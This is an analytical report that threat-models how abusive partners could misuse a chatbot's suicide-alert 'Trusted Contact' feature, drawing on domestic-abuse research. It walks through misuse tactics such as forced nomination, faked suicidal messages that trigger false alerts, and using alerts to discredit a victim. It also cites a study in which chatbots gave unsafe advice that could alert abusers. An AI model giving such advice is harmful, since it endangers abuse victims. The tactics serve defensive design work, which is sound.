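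Khandkar and colleagues cite a survey by Ceccio and colleagues that found more than 2,000 different devices in online shops that could be used to spy on a partner. Many were openly advertised for that purpose.

### Links that survive separation

Accounts can stay linked long after a relationship ends. Freed, Havron and colleagues (2019), in *Is my phone hacked?*, analysed conversations with 31 of the New York clinic's clients, all but one of whom no longer lived with the abuser. Four were still on a phone plan with the abuser or his relatives. One of them shared her plan with a close relative of his and no longer remembered how to log in. She said they had had the same account for many years.

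Such a relative may pass information about her to the abuser without meaning any harm. Twelve of the 31 clients said that abusers had harassed or intimidated them through other people, including children, friends and colleagues. In the 2018 interviews, friends who did not know about the abuse had also passed information to the abuser. If a survivor replaces her ex-husband with his sister as her emergency contact, the sister may still pass the alerts on to him.

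Many of these links stay in place because of children. In at least ten cases in the 2018 study, the abuser gave a phone to a child he shared with the survivor. A social worker explained that the child is excited to have a phone, and the abuser uses it to find out what is going on in the home. If he has a legal right to contact the child, the survivor may not be allowed to take the phone away. Professionals later urged the researchers designing the clinic's questionnaire to ask about children's devices, which turned out to be the abuser's likely source of information in several cases.

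Survivors can also lose the ability to end a link. Many change their phone number to escape an abuser, but services may still send security codes to the old one. One client asked the clinic whether this meant she could no longer reset anything. Abusers sometimes cause the same problem deliberately. A case manager described one who took over a woman's accounts, so the code she needed to get back into Facebook went to a phone he had.

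Because cutting a link can provoke an abuser, the clinic asked clients to make a safety plan with a professional before changing anything. They considered what a change would reveal to the abuser, what it would stop him from seeing, and how he was likely to react. Some clients decided they weren't ready, and the technologists respected that. They also respected the choice of one client who wanted to change everything that day. She said she was tired of living like this and would call the police if he did anything.

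Freed and colleagues (2018) suggested a middle course for dealing with spyware, using tools that would let a survivor keep sending the abuser harmless data. Nobody in the study had tested this. The abuser's link would still work, but the survivor would control it.

### What has changed since these studies

Some details in the older research are outdated. The forum posts are from 2019 and earlier, and the clinic examined a BlackBerry. Havron and colleagues expected their questions about relationships and shared accounts to stay useful for a long time, but thought their guides to particular settings would need frequent updates. The same is probably true of the findings. A designer can still learn from the woman who read her partner's messages on the family iPad, even if Apple has since changed the menus.

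The places where people seek advice have changed more. By 2020 the two specialist infidelity forums were already losing activity while the Reddit group grew rapidly. Victims now ask chatbots for help as well. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract 2,797 questions from victims about abuse involving technology from 3,267 posts written between 2014 and 2024 on a Reddit forum about stalking. It compared the answers from Google results, Reddit replies and five conversational AI systems, two of them built for survivors.

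The team looked for damaging guidance, such as advice that could alert an abuser or destroy evidence. In the hand-checked sample, such guidance appeared in 17.3% of web pages, 13.3% of Reddit threads and 19.6% of the AI systems' answers. Every AI system sometimes gave answers that did not account for the risk that an abuser would react violently. HopeChat, one of the two systems built for survivors, did worse than the general-purpose models on several measures.

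These results matter for alerts because a woman may ask a chatbot how to get away from her partner, and the same chatbot might notify him. Abusers also use general-purpose chatbots. Even on a forum for stalking victims, Tabassum and colleagues found 242 questions that seemed to come from people with abusive intentions.

More survivors can now get expert help. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* lists clinics in New York, Madison, Berkeley and Seattle, but notes that they have limited resources for each person. In the New York study, scheduling consultations alone took many hours a week. A service can't assume that a user who has trouble with an alert link will have a technologist to help her decide whether to end it.

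### How far the evidence goes

The forum study shows what people recommend, but the researchers couldn't check whether anyone followed the advice or tell how many posters were abusers. Some were probably hurt people who read a few of their partner's messages and stopped. The researchers chose the forums because they contained a lot of talk about surveillance, so the 78% of threads that featured it on one forum can't be used to estimate how common it is among couples in general. Private groups and forums in other languages may be different.

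The interviews and clinics reached people who had already found help in one city. All 39 survivors in the 2018 study were women, as were 43 of the clinic's 44 clients, and most had been in relationships with men. The clinic's clients were particularly worried about technology, which probably raised the share with problems. The interview counts are even harder to turn into rates. The 27 participants who mentioned controlled accounts include survivors describing their own lives and professionals recalling clients, perhaps many each.

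The studies overlap, so they support one another less than separate studies would. The 31 clients in *Is my phone hacked?* came from the same field study as the 44, so the two samples can't be added together. Nicola Dell and Thomas Ristenpart of Cornell Tech co-wrote the forum study, the 2018 interview study and both clinic papers. Still, shared phone plans and cloud accounts appear in posts by would-be spies, in survivors' reports and on the devices that technologists inspected. This is strong evidence that abusers can and do use such links. Designers don't need to know how common a tactic is to check whether a new feature allows it, but frequency matters when a safeguard would make the feature less useful to everyone else.

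*Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. The interviews and clinics mostly reached people living apart from the abuser. Only one of the 39 survivors in the 2018 study said she lived with a partner, and only one of the 44 clinic clients still lived with the abuser. These studies therefore provide the least evidence about people like the invented wife, whose husband could read an alert and be in her room a minute later.

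They also say little about coercive parents, adult children or carers. Havron and colleagues thought their methods might help victims of elder abuse or parental abuse, but left this to later research. Some of the tactics would carry over easily, since a parent can own a phone or pay for a plan just as a husband can. But the law, the victim's age and the reasons for monitoring may differ, so designers shouldn't assume that a safeguard against abusive partners will also work against abusive relatives or carers.

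National surveys give rates of abuse but don't describe abusers' tactics. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites a US government survey from 2016 and 2017 in which 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men had been stalked by an intimate partner. These figures include stalking without any technology, and they don't show how many of the partners had a link to the victim's accounts.

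## What could a coercive person do with an alert link?

Before releasing a product, security engineers often build a threat model, which describes what needs protection, who might attack it, what that person could do and what would stop them. Such a model can show how someone might misuse an alert link before anyone has reported harm. But most threat models are about strangers, so one for alerts has to begin with partners and relatives.

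### Why threat models leave out the abusive partner

Levy and Schneier use the term "intimate threat" for a privacy violation by someone close to the victim, such as a spouse, parent, child or friend. They identify four features that these threats often share:

- **Mixed motives.** The attacker may want to protect, control or punish the other person, sometimes all at once. Because emotion drives him, he may go to lengths that make no sense for a thief.
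- **Shared space.** He can see her screen, pick up her phone and watch her type.
- **Unequal power.** Law, money, custom or ownership of an account may give him authority over her. The balance can shift, as when an ageing parent comes to depend on a grown child.
- **Deep knowledge.** He knows her history, her health, perhaps her immigration status. This helps him guess passwords and also gives him things to threaten her with.

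"Attacker" is used neutrally here and includes a worried father who looks through his daughter's messages. Levy and Schneier add that some intimate threats are better understood as involuntary disclosure, in which information reaches a person who may never have tried to get it. A third-party alert can disclose information in this way.

In *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, Slupska and Tanczer (2021) explain why security specialists rarely plan for abusive partners. Most products treat anyone with the right password as a legitimate user, and an abusive partner often has it. Security researchers study attackers with valid logins as "insider threats", but they nearly always mean disgruntled or careless employees. Companies also tend to rank threats by financial loss, so they give little weight to fear or a damaged reputation. Slupska also wrote the review of smart-home research that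 Levy and Schneier cite. Only one paper in that review explicitly discussed partner violence, and it played down the risk and left potential victims to protect themselves.

*Threat Me Right* (2025) adds that existing threat-modelling tools are designed to find dangers to a system, but an abuser may endanger a person by using the system as intended. For example, every component could work correctly and an alert about a suicidal woman could still reach her violent husband within the hour.

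To account for the abuser, Slupska and Tanczer borrow four questions from the security specialist Adam Shostack: what are you building, what can go wrong with it, what should you do about that, and did you do a decent job? They apply these to an imaginary smart lock that opens from a phone. The lock's "Owner" can see who came and went and can remove other people's access, while a "Guest" can only lock and unlock the door. Without any technical skill, an abusive Owner could monitor his partner's movements, shut her out, or unlock the door just before she gets home so that she doubts the lock or her own memory.

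They also list five common threats from technology-facilitated abuse: access through ownership, compromised accounts or devices, harmful messages, exposure of private information, and gaslighting, in which the abuser manipulates a device to make the victim feel she is losing her sanity. Alert links fit this list awkwardly because the recipient doesn't need to own or break into a device or account. The service sends him private information with the user's recorded consent.

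### Abusability testing

Abusability testing means testing a product before release for the ways an abuser could use it as designed. Soltani, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, presented the idea at a security conference in *Abusability Testing* (2019). According to SoS-VO's *Security Isn't Enough. Silicon Valley Needs 'Abusability' Testing*, a summary of a Wired article, he wanted companies to take abusability as seriously as security and to consider ordinary users as well as hackers. Strohmayer, Slupska and colleagues' *Trust and Abusability Toolkit* (2021) develops the idea, and Brown, Harkin and Tanczer's *Safeguarding the "Internet of Things" for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* (2025) applies it to household devices.

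The designer Eva PenzeyMoog describes a practical version in A List Apart's excerpt from her book *Design for Safety*. A team first reads about how people have abused similar products and interviews advocates and survivors, offering to pay them. It then sketches an abuser and one or more survivors, each with goals, and spends several hours thinking up new ways to abuse the product. After designing safeguards, the team tests them with someone who doesn't know the product.

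In abuser testing, the team gives a tester an abuser's goal and, unlike in ordinary usability testing, hopes they fail. For a fitness app, the goal might be to find out where an ex-girlfriend with a private profile now lives. If the tester can work it out from her running routes or her followers, the app enables stalking. Survivor testing checks whether a victim can discover what is happening and regain control. For a smart thermostat, this means checking whether she can find out who keeps changing the temperature and remove that person's access.

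An abuser might want to become the user's alert contact, learn when she confides in the chatbot, and notice if she removes him. A survivor might want to refuse him safely, know what he will be told, and remove him without his finding out. Under Trusted Contact's published rules, a tester playing the abuser could achieve all three of his goals if he could pressure the user into naming him.

OpenAI says it developed the feature with help from clinicians, researchers and organisations specialising in mental health and suicide prevention, including a network of more than 260 physicians and the American Psychological Association. The launch announcement names no domestic abuse organisation and mentions no test of this kind, though OpenAI may have done such work without publishing it.

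### What needs protection, and what the insider can do

A threat model for alerts has at least four assets to protect:

- **Physical safety.** The user may be in danger from herself, from the recipient or from both.
- **Privacy.** This includes what she wrote and the fact that she wrote it.
- **Freedom to seek help.** She should be able to ask a chatbot, a helpline or a friend for help without first calculating who will find out.
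- **Credibility.** If she describes abuse, relatives, doctors, police and judges need to be willing to believe her.

An alert reduces the user's privacy somewhat to protect her life. This is often worthwhile if the recipient is kind, but if the recipient is coercive, she can lose all four.

The insider's powers follow closely from the features Levy and Schneier describe. He shares her devices, knows her well and can punish her. He also appears legitimate, because other people see a worried husband or father. Alerts especially strengthen this appearance of legitimacy. A trusted contact can openly say that OpenAI told him, whereas a man who secretly reads his wife's messages has to hide how he knows what they contain.

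The table covers each step of an alert link from start to finish. "Similar tools" means researchers have recorded the same kind of tactic with passwords, shared accounts, location sharing or message notices. "Inferred" means the misuse follows from the published rules and what researchers know about abusers, but nobody has recorded it. No step meets the standard for a third label, "documented for AI alerts".

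| Step | Possible misuse | Harm | Assumption that fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Pressuring someone to name you | The abuser takes the only place | The user chooses freely | Similar tools |
| Standing link | Using the link as a warning to keep quiet | The user stops confiding | A link does nothing until an alert goes out | Inferred |
| Trigger | Raising a false alert from a shared device | Others doubt the user's word or sanity | The account holder is the person typing | Inferred |
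| Message | Drawing conclusions from the bare fact of an alert | Loss of privacy | Leaving out the conversation keeps it secret | Similar tools |
| Response | Punishing the user or tightening control | Injury, isolation, loss of credibility | A person who hears of danger will help | Similar tools for punishment; otherwise inferred |
| Exit | Discovering the removal and retaliating | Violence, or a forced return to the link | People can safely know who removed them | Similar tools |

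The invented wife and husband from the opening example, here called Ruth and Colin, can show how the steps connect. Both are adults with personal accounts, and the rules OpenAI published between May and August 2026 apply.

### Nomination: Colin becomes the contact

Colin tells Ruth to add him as her contact. She would have preferred her sister, but OpenAI allows only one contact per account, so an alert that might have reached someone safe will now go to him. Ruth ticks the consent box and he accepts the invitation that evening.

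If Ruth had already named her sister, Colin could have made Ruth replace her as the contact. OpenAI would then have notified the sister that she had been removed. Such a notice is dangerous when it goes to an abuser, but here it might have prompted the sister to call Ruth and ask what was wrong. But she might not have worried, since OpenAI tells contacts that there can be several reasons for a removal.

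OpenAI's sample wording for raising the subject, such as "How do you feel about this?", suits a user who had the idea and is asking a contact who may be reluctant. None of it would help Ruth turn down someone who insists on being her contact.

A coercive person could force someone to name them as the contact for chatbot alerts. No researcher has yet described this happening, but many abusers have demanded passwords and shared locations, and this would be the same kind of demand.

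### The standing link: Ruth watches what she writes

For months no alert goes out. Ruth still uses ChatGPT for recipes and work emails, but not to ask about her panic attacks or why she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up. She can't tell from OpenAI's phrase "serious safety concern" which words would lead to an alert, so she avoids anything that might. She also stops writing about Colin, although complaints about a husband shouldn't set off an alert by themselves.

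Ruth has lost a place to ask for help, and OpenAI can't tell, because its software can't distinguish someone who has stopped writing about despair from someone who feels better. This harm is an inference from the design, and some users might instead feel safer and write more freely because a contact can be alerted.

Colin can increase the effect by bluffing. In Slupska and Tanczer's smart-lock example, an abuser claims to have had more access than he did, which leaves the victim unsure how safe she is. Colin might similarly claim to get a message whenever Ruth complains about him. ChatGPT always warns the user before sending an alert, so if Ruth knows this and has seen no warning, she can conclude that he is lying, as long as nobody else has been using her account.

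He also knows Ruth's passcode, so he can check that the link is still there by asking ChatGPT on her phone about her contact's status. The link then becomes a test of loyalty, and Ruth keeps it because removing it would look like a confession. Levy and Schneier borrow the term "performative vulnerability" from other researchers for how people leave themselves open to those close to them to show trust.

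### The trigger: who is typing?

OpenAI acknowledges that its systems sometimes misread a conversation, which can cause a false alert, but someone could also cause one deliberately. Suppose Colin uses Ruth's unlocked phone to write suicidal messages as though he were her. The software and the reviewers would then be assessing a suicidal conversation in Ruth's account. The reviewers may notice something odd, but their task is to judge whether the words indicate danger, and OpenAI describes no check on who wrote them. Because Colin has the phone, he would see the warning meant to protect Ruth.

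He would gain little by alerting himself except a genuine message from OpenAI connecting Ruth with suicide, which he could show to her mother, her doctor or a family court. Ruth would say that she never wrote anything like that, and people might take her denial as a sign of how ill she was. She might even find the conversation in her own history and begin to wonder whether she had written it.

The tactic could also do damage when the contact is safe. If Ruth's sister received the alerts and Ruth denied a few of them, her sister would come to distrust either the alerts or Ruth, and might then ignore a real alert.

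Nobody has reported a false alert of this kind. Researchers have recorded abusers getting into victims' accounts, and Slupska and Tanczer list impersonation and gaslighting among the threats from their imaginary lock. All three rely on designers assuming that each account is used by only one person. Levy and Schneier cite abundant research showing that people share devices that companies consider personal.

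In this case Colin doesn't need a false alert. One night, after he has threatened her, Ruth writes to ChatGPT that she wants to die and that he is the reason. ChatGPT warns her that it may notify her contact, who is Colin. It also encourages her to contact him herself and suggests ways to start the conversation. This urges Ruth to confide in the man who threatened her, though for most users the same advice would be a reasonable attempt to bring in human help.

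### The message: what a short alert gives away

The reviewers decide that the danger may be serious, and OpenAI alerts Colin. It helps that he doesn't see Ruth's words, because he can't learn from the alert that she blamed him, asked about a refuge or has been offered a spare room by a colleague. If they lived apart and he had no access to her account, this could keep an escape plan secret.

But from the alert alone, Colin learns that Ruth has probably been thinking about suicide, that she told a chatbot and not him, and that trained reviewers were worried. He can also estimate when she wrote to the chatbot. OpenAI aims to finish its reviews in under an hour, so it was most likely this evening, soon after he threatened her. He can guess the rest of what she wrote, whereas a stranger who intercepted the same alert would learn much less without knowing what had happened in the house.

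The alert also gives Colin a reason to search Ruth's phone and a rough idea of which conversation to look for. D'Rosario (2025) warned in *AI's Next Safety Test* that if someone asks a chatbot how to leave safely, the exchange can remain visible in the sidebar to anyone who shares the device. If Ruth deletes the conversation before Colin finds it, he will know that she has deleted something. OpenAI's limits therefore protect her only if the person who receives the alert doesn't also have her passcode.

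Levy and Schneier give two examples of how much a small piece of data can reveal to the right person. A Saudi government website let men sign up for a text message if a woman under their guardianship tried to board a plane. The alert was useful to a guardian even if he didn't know where she was going or why. In another case, an internet-connected scale exposed an affair by sending a reading of somebody else's weight to the phone of the cheating person's partner.

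### The response: punishment that looks like care

Colin can follow nearly all of OpenAI's advice to contacts and still hurt Ruth, and to a neighbour he would look like an attentive husband. He chooses a private moment, as advised, so there are no witnesses when he asks what she has been telling the chatbot about him. OpenAI also suggests agreeing on a time to check in again, which for Ruth means another interrogation. He takes her phone on the grounds that the chatbot has been upsetting her, and tells her sister not to visit because Ruth needs rest.

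Researchers have documented abusers punishing people over much less information. In the New York interviews, for example, one abuser used WhatsApp read notices against a woman. Ruth's case is worse in one respect, because she was already suicidal when Colin received the alert. His reaction could endanger her life even if he never touches her.

Colin can also use the alert against Ruth later. If she tells the police that he threatens her, he can answer that she has been unwell and that even OpenAI was worried. This would be mental-health coercion, the use of a person's real or alleged mental illness to control, discredit or threaten them. The tactic is older than chatbots, but an alert lets Colin cite a company with no stake in the marriage. The message doesn't diagnose anything. It includes a caution that OpenAI's systems may have misread the conversation, but he can leave that out when he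 repeats the message.

Suppose instead that Ruth has moved out and forgotten to remove him. The alert doesn't include her address, so Colin calls her mother and her friends, truthfully says he has had a message that Ruth may be suicidal, and asks where she is. Friends who didn't know about abuse have given abusers information before, and here they would believe they were saving her life. Nobody has recorded an alert being used this way, but it would take only a few phone calls.

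### The exit: Colin finds out

Ruth decides to remove Colin as her contact, which she can do in a minute. OpenAI then sends him a brief notice, and he is in the next room when it arrives.

Levy and Schneier criticised the same design in Apple's location sharing in 2020. When a user stopped sharing her location, the other person got a notice in the message thread, and Levy and Schneier knew of no setting to prevent it. They called this the "blank slate" problem, because cutting off an abuser's access without plausible deniability may be the worst thing a victim can do. Slupska and Tanczer similarly conclude that a victim who is the Owner of the smart lock they discuss, with every formal power over the system, may still face violence when she removes the abuser's account.

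Ruth has one fairly plausible excuse. She could say she was updating Colin's phone number, which also involves removing him. The excuse works only if a new invitation follows. Once he accepts it, the link is back, and he knows she has tried to leave.

Without the notice he might have taken longer to find out, but he could still have looked in her settings. So a silent exit would protect Ruth less than it would protect someone who lives apart from the abuser or whose phone he can't open. Ruth may decide it is safest to leave the link in place and never write anything serious to ChatGPT again. In OpenAI's records, she would then look like a user with an active trusted contact and no recent crises.

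### The link in reverse

The coercive person could also be the user rather than the recipient. Suppose Ruth has left Colin and blocked his number, and he names her as his trusted contact. OpenAI would email her an invitation containing his name and email address, and might also send it by text or WhatsApp. Slupska and Tanczer describe a comparable threat with the smart lock. When an abuser tries to get in with a phone that has no access, the victim gets a notification and is frightened to learn that he has been at the door.

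OpenAI's block on repeat invitations would protect Ruth if she declined the invitation. It doesn't clearly apply if she ignores it until it expires, as many people would with an unwelcome message.

If a woman agreed to be her partner's alert contact while they were still together, she may keep receiving alerts about his suicidal messages after they separate, each asking her to reach out to him. She can stop being his contact by writing to OpenAI Support, but this can take up to a week. If an abuser threatens suicide to stop his partner from leaving, OpenAI would be passing the threat on to her. He might mean the threat, which would make it harder for her to ignore and for reviewers to filter out. This misuse is also inferred.

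### Has anyone reported misuse of an AI alert?

Web and news searches found no report of a partner or parent misusing an AI alert. NPR's September 2026 report on Trusted Contact didn't describe such a case either.

This is only weak evidence that the alerts are safe. Trusted Contact had existed for only about seven months by early December 2026, and alerts are probably rare. A woman in Ruth's position would have strong reasons not to talk to a reporter. If she did ask for help, her case worker might record threats and a confiscated phone without asking what had alarmed her husband.

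There is little research on this either. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six of the 12 concerned one companion chatbot, Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier, before any of the alerts described here existed. The review also found four recent policy reports on such harms, and concluded that the harms were developing faster than the research.

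The companies publish little that would fill the gap. D'Rosario pointed out that OpenAI had worked with more than 170 clinicians and reported up to 80% fewer undesired responses in mental-health conversations, but had made no comparable effort on coercive control. He called on AI companies to disclose how often users ask about domestic violence and what happens when they do.

The answer to Slupska and Tanczer's last question, whether the designers did a decent job, depends partly on such data. They recommend comparing a threat model with reported incidents to see which threats the designers missed. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI is best placed to make this comparison. Its reviewers could count how often a user describes her contact as the cause of her distress. OpenAI also says it may process records of whether people accepted, declined or were removed as contacts. Those records could show how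 often a user removes someone and adds the same person back a day later. Some users will do this because someone forced them to, and others because they need to correct a phone number.

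## How often might an alert reach the person causing the distress?

OpenAI hasn't published a count of alerts that went to an abuser, and may not have made one. To estimate it, outsiders would need to know what share of alerts concern someone with an abusive partner or relative, which surveys give a fair idea of. They would also need to know how many of those people have the abuser as their contact, which nobody has measured.

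### How many suicidal people have an abusive partner?

The most useful figures come from *Intimate partner violence, suicidality, and self-harm* (McManus, Walby and colleagues, 2022), which analysed England's 2014 Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey. The survey selected one person aged 16 or over from each of a random sample of homes, and 57% of those selected took part. Participants answered the questions about abuse privately, on the interviewer's laptop. They said whether a current or former partner had ever pushed or hit them, forced sexual contact on them, kept them from their share of the household money, repeatedly belittled them, or sent them threatening or obscene messages.

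Of the 7,058 people who answered, 21.4% had experienced at least one of these at some time and 4.1% in the past year. The share was much higher among people who had recently been suicidal:

| Share with an abusive partner or ex-partner in the past year | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year | 3.9% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| People with suicidal thoughts in the past year | 19.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
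| People who attempted suicide in the past year | 34.8% | 9.4% | 23.1% |

The last row is based on only 44 participants who had attempted suicide in the past year, nine of whom reported recent abuse. A simple calculation that ignores the survey's weighting puts the true share between about 11% and 34%. The figure for suicidal thoughts is more reliable because it comes from 352 people. Users whose messages lead to an alert probably fall between the two groups, since reviewers look for serious danger and many people with suicidal thoughts never come close to acting on them.

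These percentages could be too low for estimating how many users live with coercive control. The survey didn't cover people in refuges, prisons and hostels, and someone who lives with a violent partner may not report it, even when answering on a laptop. The questions also left out monitoring and isolation, so a husband who reads his wife's messages and chooses her friends wouldn't count unless he also did something on the list. The percentages could also be too high, because they include people who were pushed once, which isn't enough to show a pattern of domination.

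A second English source gives similar rates for a different group. *Recent intimate partner violence among people with chronic mental illness* (Khalifeh, Oram and colleagues, 2015) used the answers of 23,222 adults to the 2010/11 British Crime Survey. Among those with a chronic mental illness, 21% of women and 10% of men reported abuse by a partner in the past year.

The overlap also appears outside England. *Mental and Physical Health and Intimate Partner Violence against Women*, a literature review, describes a World Health Organization study at 15 sites in ten countries. Women who had experienced physical or sexual violence from a partner were three times as likely as other women to have thought about suicide, and almost four times as likely to have attempted it. *Intimate partner violence, suicide and self-harm in Sri Lanka* (Bandara, Page and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sri Lankan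 districts with more partner violence tended to have more suicides. This is weaker evidence, because the people who died weren't necessarily the ones with violent partners.

Most of this research leaves out relatives, but *Domestic Coercive Control and Common Mental Disorders among Women in Informal Settlements* surveyed more than 4,000 married or formerly married women in Mumbai about control by their husbands and their husbands' families. Of these women, 71% reported at least one form of control, and they had about twice the odds of suicidal thinking. Changing her alert contact from her husband to her mother-in-law might not make such a woman safer.

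### Does the abuse cause the suicidal thoughts?

McManus and colleagues found that the odds of having suicidal thoughts were 4.6 times as high for people whose partners had abused them in the past year as for other people (an odds ratio of 4.6). The odds are the number of people in a group who had such thoughts divided by the number who didn't.

Other factors explain some of that difference. People with abusive partners were more likely to rent their homes and live in poor areas, and people who had ever had one were twice as likely to have been through five or more other serious troubles, such as bereavement, homelessness or redundancy. After adjusting for these factors and for age, gender, ethnicity and marital status, the odds ratio was 3.05 for suicidal thoughts (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 4.56) and 3.79 for suicide attempts (1.90 to 7.53). For people who had experienced abuse at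 any time in their lives, the adjusted ratios were lower, at 1.85 and 2.82.

The adjustment may even have hidden some of the abuse's effect. If a man's violence makes his partner homeless and homelessness makes her suicidal, adjusting for homelessness leaves out part of the harm he caused. But the survey interviewed each person only once, so it can't establish whether the abuse or the suicidality came first, and being suicidal might make someone more vulnerable to an abuser. The team also saw signs that suicidality increased with the number of kinds of abuse, which would strengthen the case for a causal link. In the fully adjusted results for suicidal thoughts, however, the odds ratio rose from 1.29 for one kind of abuse to 2.72 for two, then fell to 2.13 for three and 2.08 for all four.

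Abuse very likely drives some people to suicidal thoughts, but the survey can't show how many. That number doesn't matter much for estimating how many alerts reach an abuser. A woman may be suicidal mainly because her mother has died, and an alert to her violent husband would still be dangerous. The cause matters more after the alert is sent, because if the husband's behaviour is making her suicidal, asking him to check on her could make the crisis worse.

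Emotional abuse was clearly linked to suicidal thoughts even after adjustment (odds ratio 1.87), but the result for physical violence was too uncertain to rule out no link. A reviewer who looks only for mentions of hitting could therefore miss many relationships in which an alert might reach the person causing the distress.

### When the suicidal user is the abuser

An alert about an abuser could also go to the person they have abused. *Perpetration of intimate partner violence and suicide attempt* (Carlisle, Whyte and colleagues, 2026) used the same English survey to study people who said they had ever pushed, hit, threatened or sexually forced a partner. About 8% of both men and women reported doing so. After adjustment for age, ethnicity, marital status, housing and area poverty, their odds of recent suicidal thoughts were more than two and a half times those of other respondents.

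Most of these links became too weak to distinguish from chance once the team also allowed for other troubles, alcohol, drugs and abuse the person had suffered. So violence towards a partner may not itself make people suicidal. The two still overlap, though, and the overlap can be large among men whose violence has brought them to court. Carlisle and colleagues cite English research in which men on court-ordered programmes for abusers had a nearly 30-fold increase in suicide rate.

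Some of these men will have named a wife or girlfriend as their contact. An alert might save such a man's life by prompting the woman he has hurt to talk with him in private. The estimate below excludes these alerts because it counts only users who are themselves victims.

### Mental-health coercion

If Colin used the alert to discredit Ruth, that would be one form of mental-health coercion. *Coercion Related to Mental Health and Substance Use* (Warshaw and Tinnon, 2018) also lists attempts to make a partner doubt her sanity, keep her from treatment or control her medication.

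The main figures come from a survey of callers to the US National Domestic Violence Hotline, which Warshaw and colleagues reported in 2014. The National Domestic Violence Hotline's *Domestic Violence Data & Research* dates the survey itself to 2012. Over six weeks, the hotline put the questions to callers who said they had experienced partner violence and weren't in immediate crisis, and 2,741 agreed to answer. They reported the following about a partner or ex-partner:

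- 85.6% said he or she had called them "crazy" or accused them of being so.
- 73.8% said the partner had deliberately done things to make them feel they were losing their mind.
- 50.2% said the partner had threatened to tell the authorities they were "crazy", to keep them from something they wanted or needed, such as custody of their children, medication or a protective order.
- 53.5% had sought professional help in the last few years for feeling upset or depressed. Of these, 49.8% said the partner had tried to stop or discourage them from getting that help or taking prescribed medication.

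The last result is about 27% of all callers. Overall, 89% had experienced at least one kind of mental-health coercion, and most of those had experienced several.

A threat to tell the authorities carries more weight if the abuser has an alert to show them, as Colin would.

The survey can't show how common this is among victims in general. Everyone who answered had already recognised the abuse and phoned for help. Warshaw and Tinnon report that people who had experienced more kinds of coercion were more likely to seek help, so callers may have had worse experiences than victims who never call. But the survey missed people in immediate crisis and people whose partners watched their phones too closely for them to call, and some of them may have been even worse off. The callers weren't asked how recently the coercion had happened or whether the partner had known of any suicidal thoughts.

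Research suggests that abusers in Britain use this tactic too. Webb (2023), in *Exploring Domestic Violence and Mental Health*, cites a survey by the charity SafeLives in which 48% of women said the abuser regularly accused them of being mentally unstable, denied the abuse and made them doubt their own thinking. Webb also reviewed 32 interview-based studies in which women described such tactics, and notes that survivors can feel that a referral to mental health services confirms the abuser's story that they are "crazy". A woman who has heard for years that nobody will believe her might experience an alert in much the same way.

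In interviews reported in *“Daddy Issues” and Diagnoses* (2024), victims of psychological abuse said that abusive partners used a woman's earlier traumas to argue that she forms "bad" attachments to men, and used her diagnoses or symptoms to make her seem unreliable.

### How suicidal thoughts can count against someone

Family courts have legitimate reasons to ask about a parent's mental health. A mother at immediate risk of suicide may need help to look after her children, and a judge who ignored that would be failing them. But a court may see her distress and overlook the violence that caused it.

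*Judicial Actors’ Understanding of the Mental Health Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence* (Heward-Belle, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 studies, mostly from the United States and Australia, and found large gaps in what judges, lawyers and court staff understood. It also cites evidence from organisations that work with survivors that courts have refused women protection orders, or given custody to abusive men, on the grounds of the abuse's effects on the women's mental health. One of the 27 studies analysed 357 published Family Court of Australia judgments in cases involving alleged child sexual abuse, and the portrayal of mothers as mentally ill was one of its five main themes.

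In *‘Family court…sucks out your soul’*, Australian family doctors described patients who avoided mental health care because a former partner might use it against them in court. One doctor estimated that about two times out of three, she saw a respected man portray his wife as "neurotic, depressed, incapable" after causing the illness he blamed her for. Doctors who support survivors through the courts will see the worst disputes, so her estimate doesn't apply to separating couples in general. *Post-separation abuse*, a review of how abuse continues after couples part, similarly concludes that mothers who get treatment for depression or anxiety caused by the abuse risk looking like unfit parents.

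Drug and alcohol use is a close parallel, and researchers have recorded abusers acting on the threat in that setting. One mother interviewed for *Cannabis and Nicotine Substance Use Coercion During the Perinatal Period* said her partner called child protective services soon after their daughter was born. He told them she had fallen asleep in a chair and nearly dropped the baby, and he blamed her smoking. The officials pointed out that cigarettes don't put people to sleep. They might have found a report of suicidal thoughts harder to dismiss.

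Abusers can also shape what professionals hear. Warshaw and Tinnon warn that clinicians often ask relatives about a patient, and that many abusers use these conversations to deny the abuse or lie about her symptoms. An alert could give an abuser the same opportunity without a clinician seeking him out. If he follows its advice and calls emergency services, he will be the first to describe her condition to them. Warshaw and Tinnon tell clinicians to ask patients in private, at every visit, whom they feel safe having present. A Trusted Contact user answers a similar question once, perhaps with the contact beside her.

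### Of 1,000 alerts, how many might reach an abuser?

Imagine 1,000 alerts to contacts that adult users have named. Suppose that 20% concern users whom a partner or relative is currently abusing, and that 30% of those users have the abuser as their contact. Both percentages are assumptions. The sum is then:

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 60 alerts to an abuser

The 20% figure has some support, as it lies between the English figures of 14.8% for people with suicidal thoughts and 23.1% for those who had attempted suicide. Those figures cover only partners and ex-partners, so adding other relatives would raise them. They also cover a whole year, so excluding abuse that has since ended would lower them. People who sign up for Trusted Contact may differ from the English public. Some victims will avoid the feature because they can guess whom they would have to name, while others will have signed up because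 their partners insisted.

The 30% has no such support, and it could be much lower or higher. Many victims would never willingly choose the person they fear, and some will have signed up precisely because they have a sister or friend they trust. But a partner is an obvious choice for anyone who signed up before the relationship turned bad, and an abuser may demand the role. The table shows how much the answer depends on it:

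| Alerts to an abuser, per 1,000 | 5% have the abuser as contact | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of alerts concern users with an abuser | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 20% | 10 | 60 | 120 |
| 30% | 15 | 90 | 180 |

If the first assumption is held at 20%, the result still ranges from 10 to 120. Even a rough measurement of whom victims name as their contact would therefore help more than better surveys of abuse.

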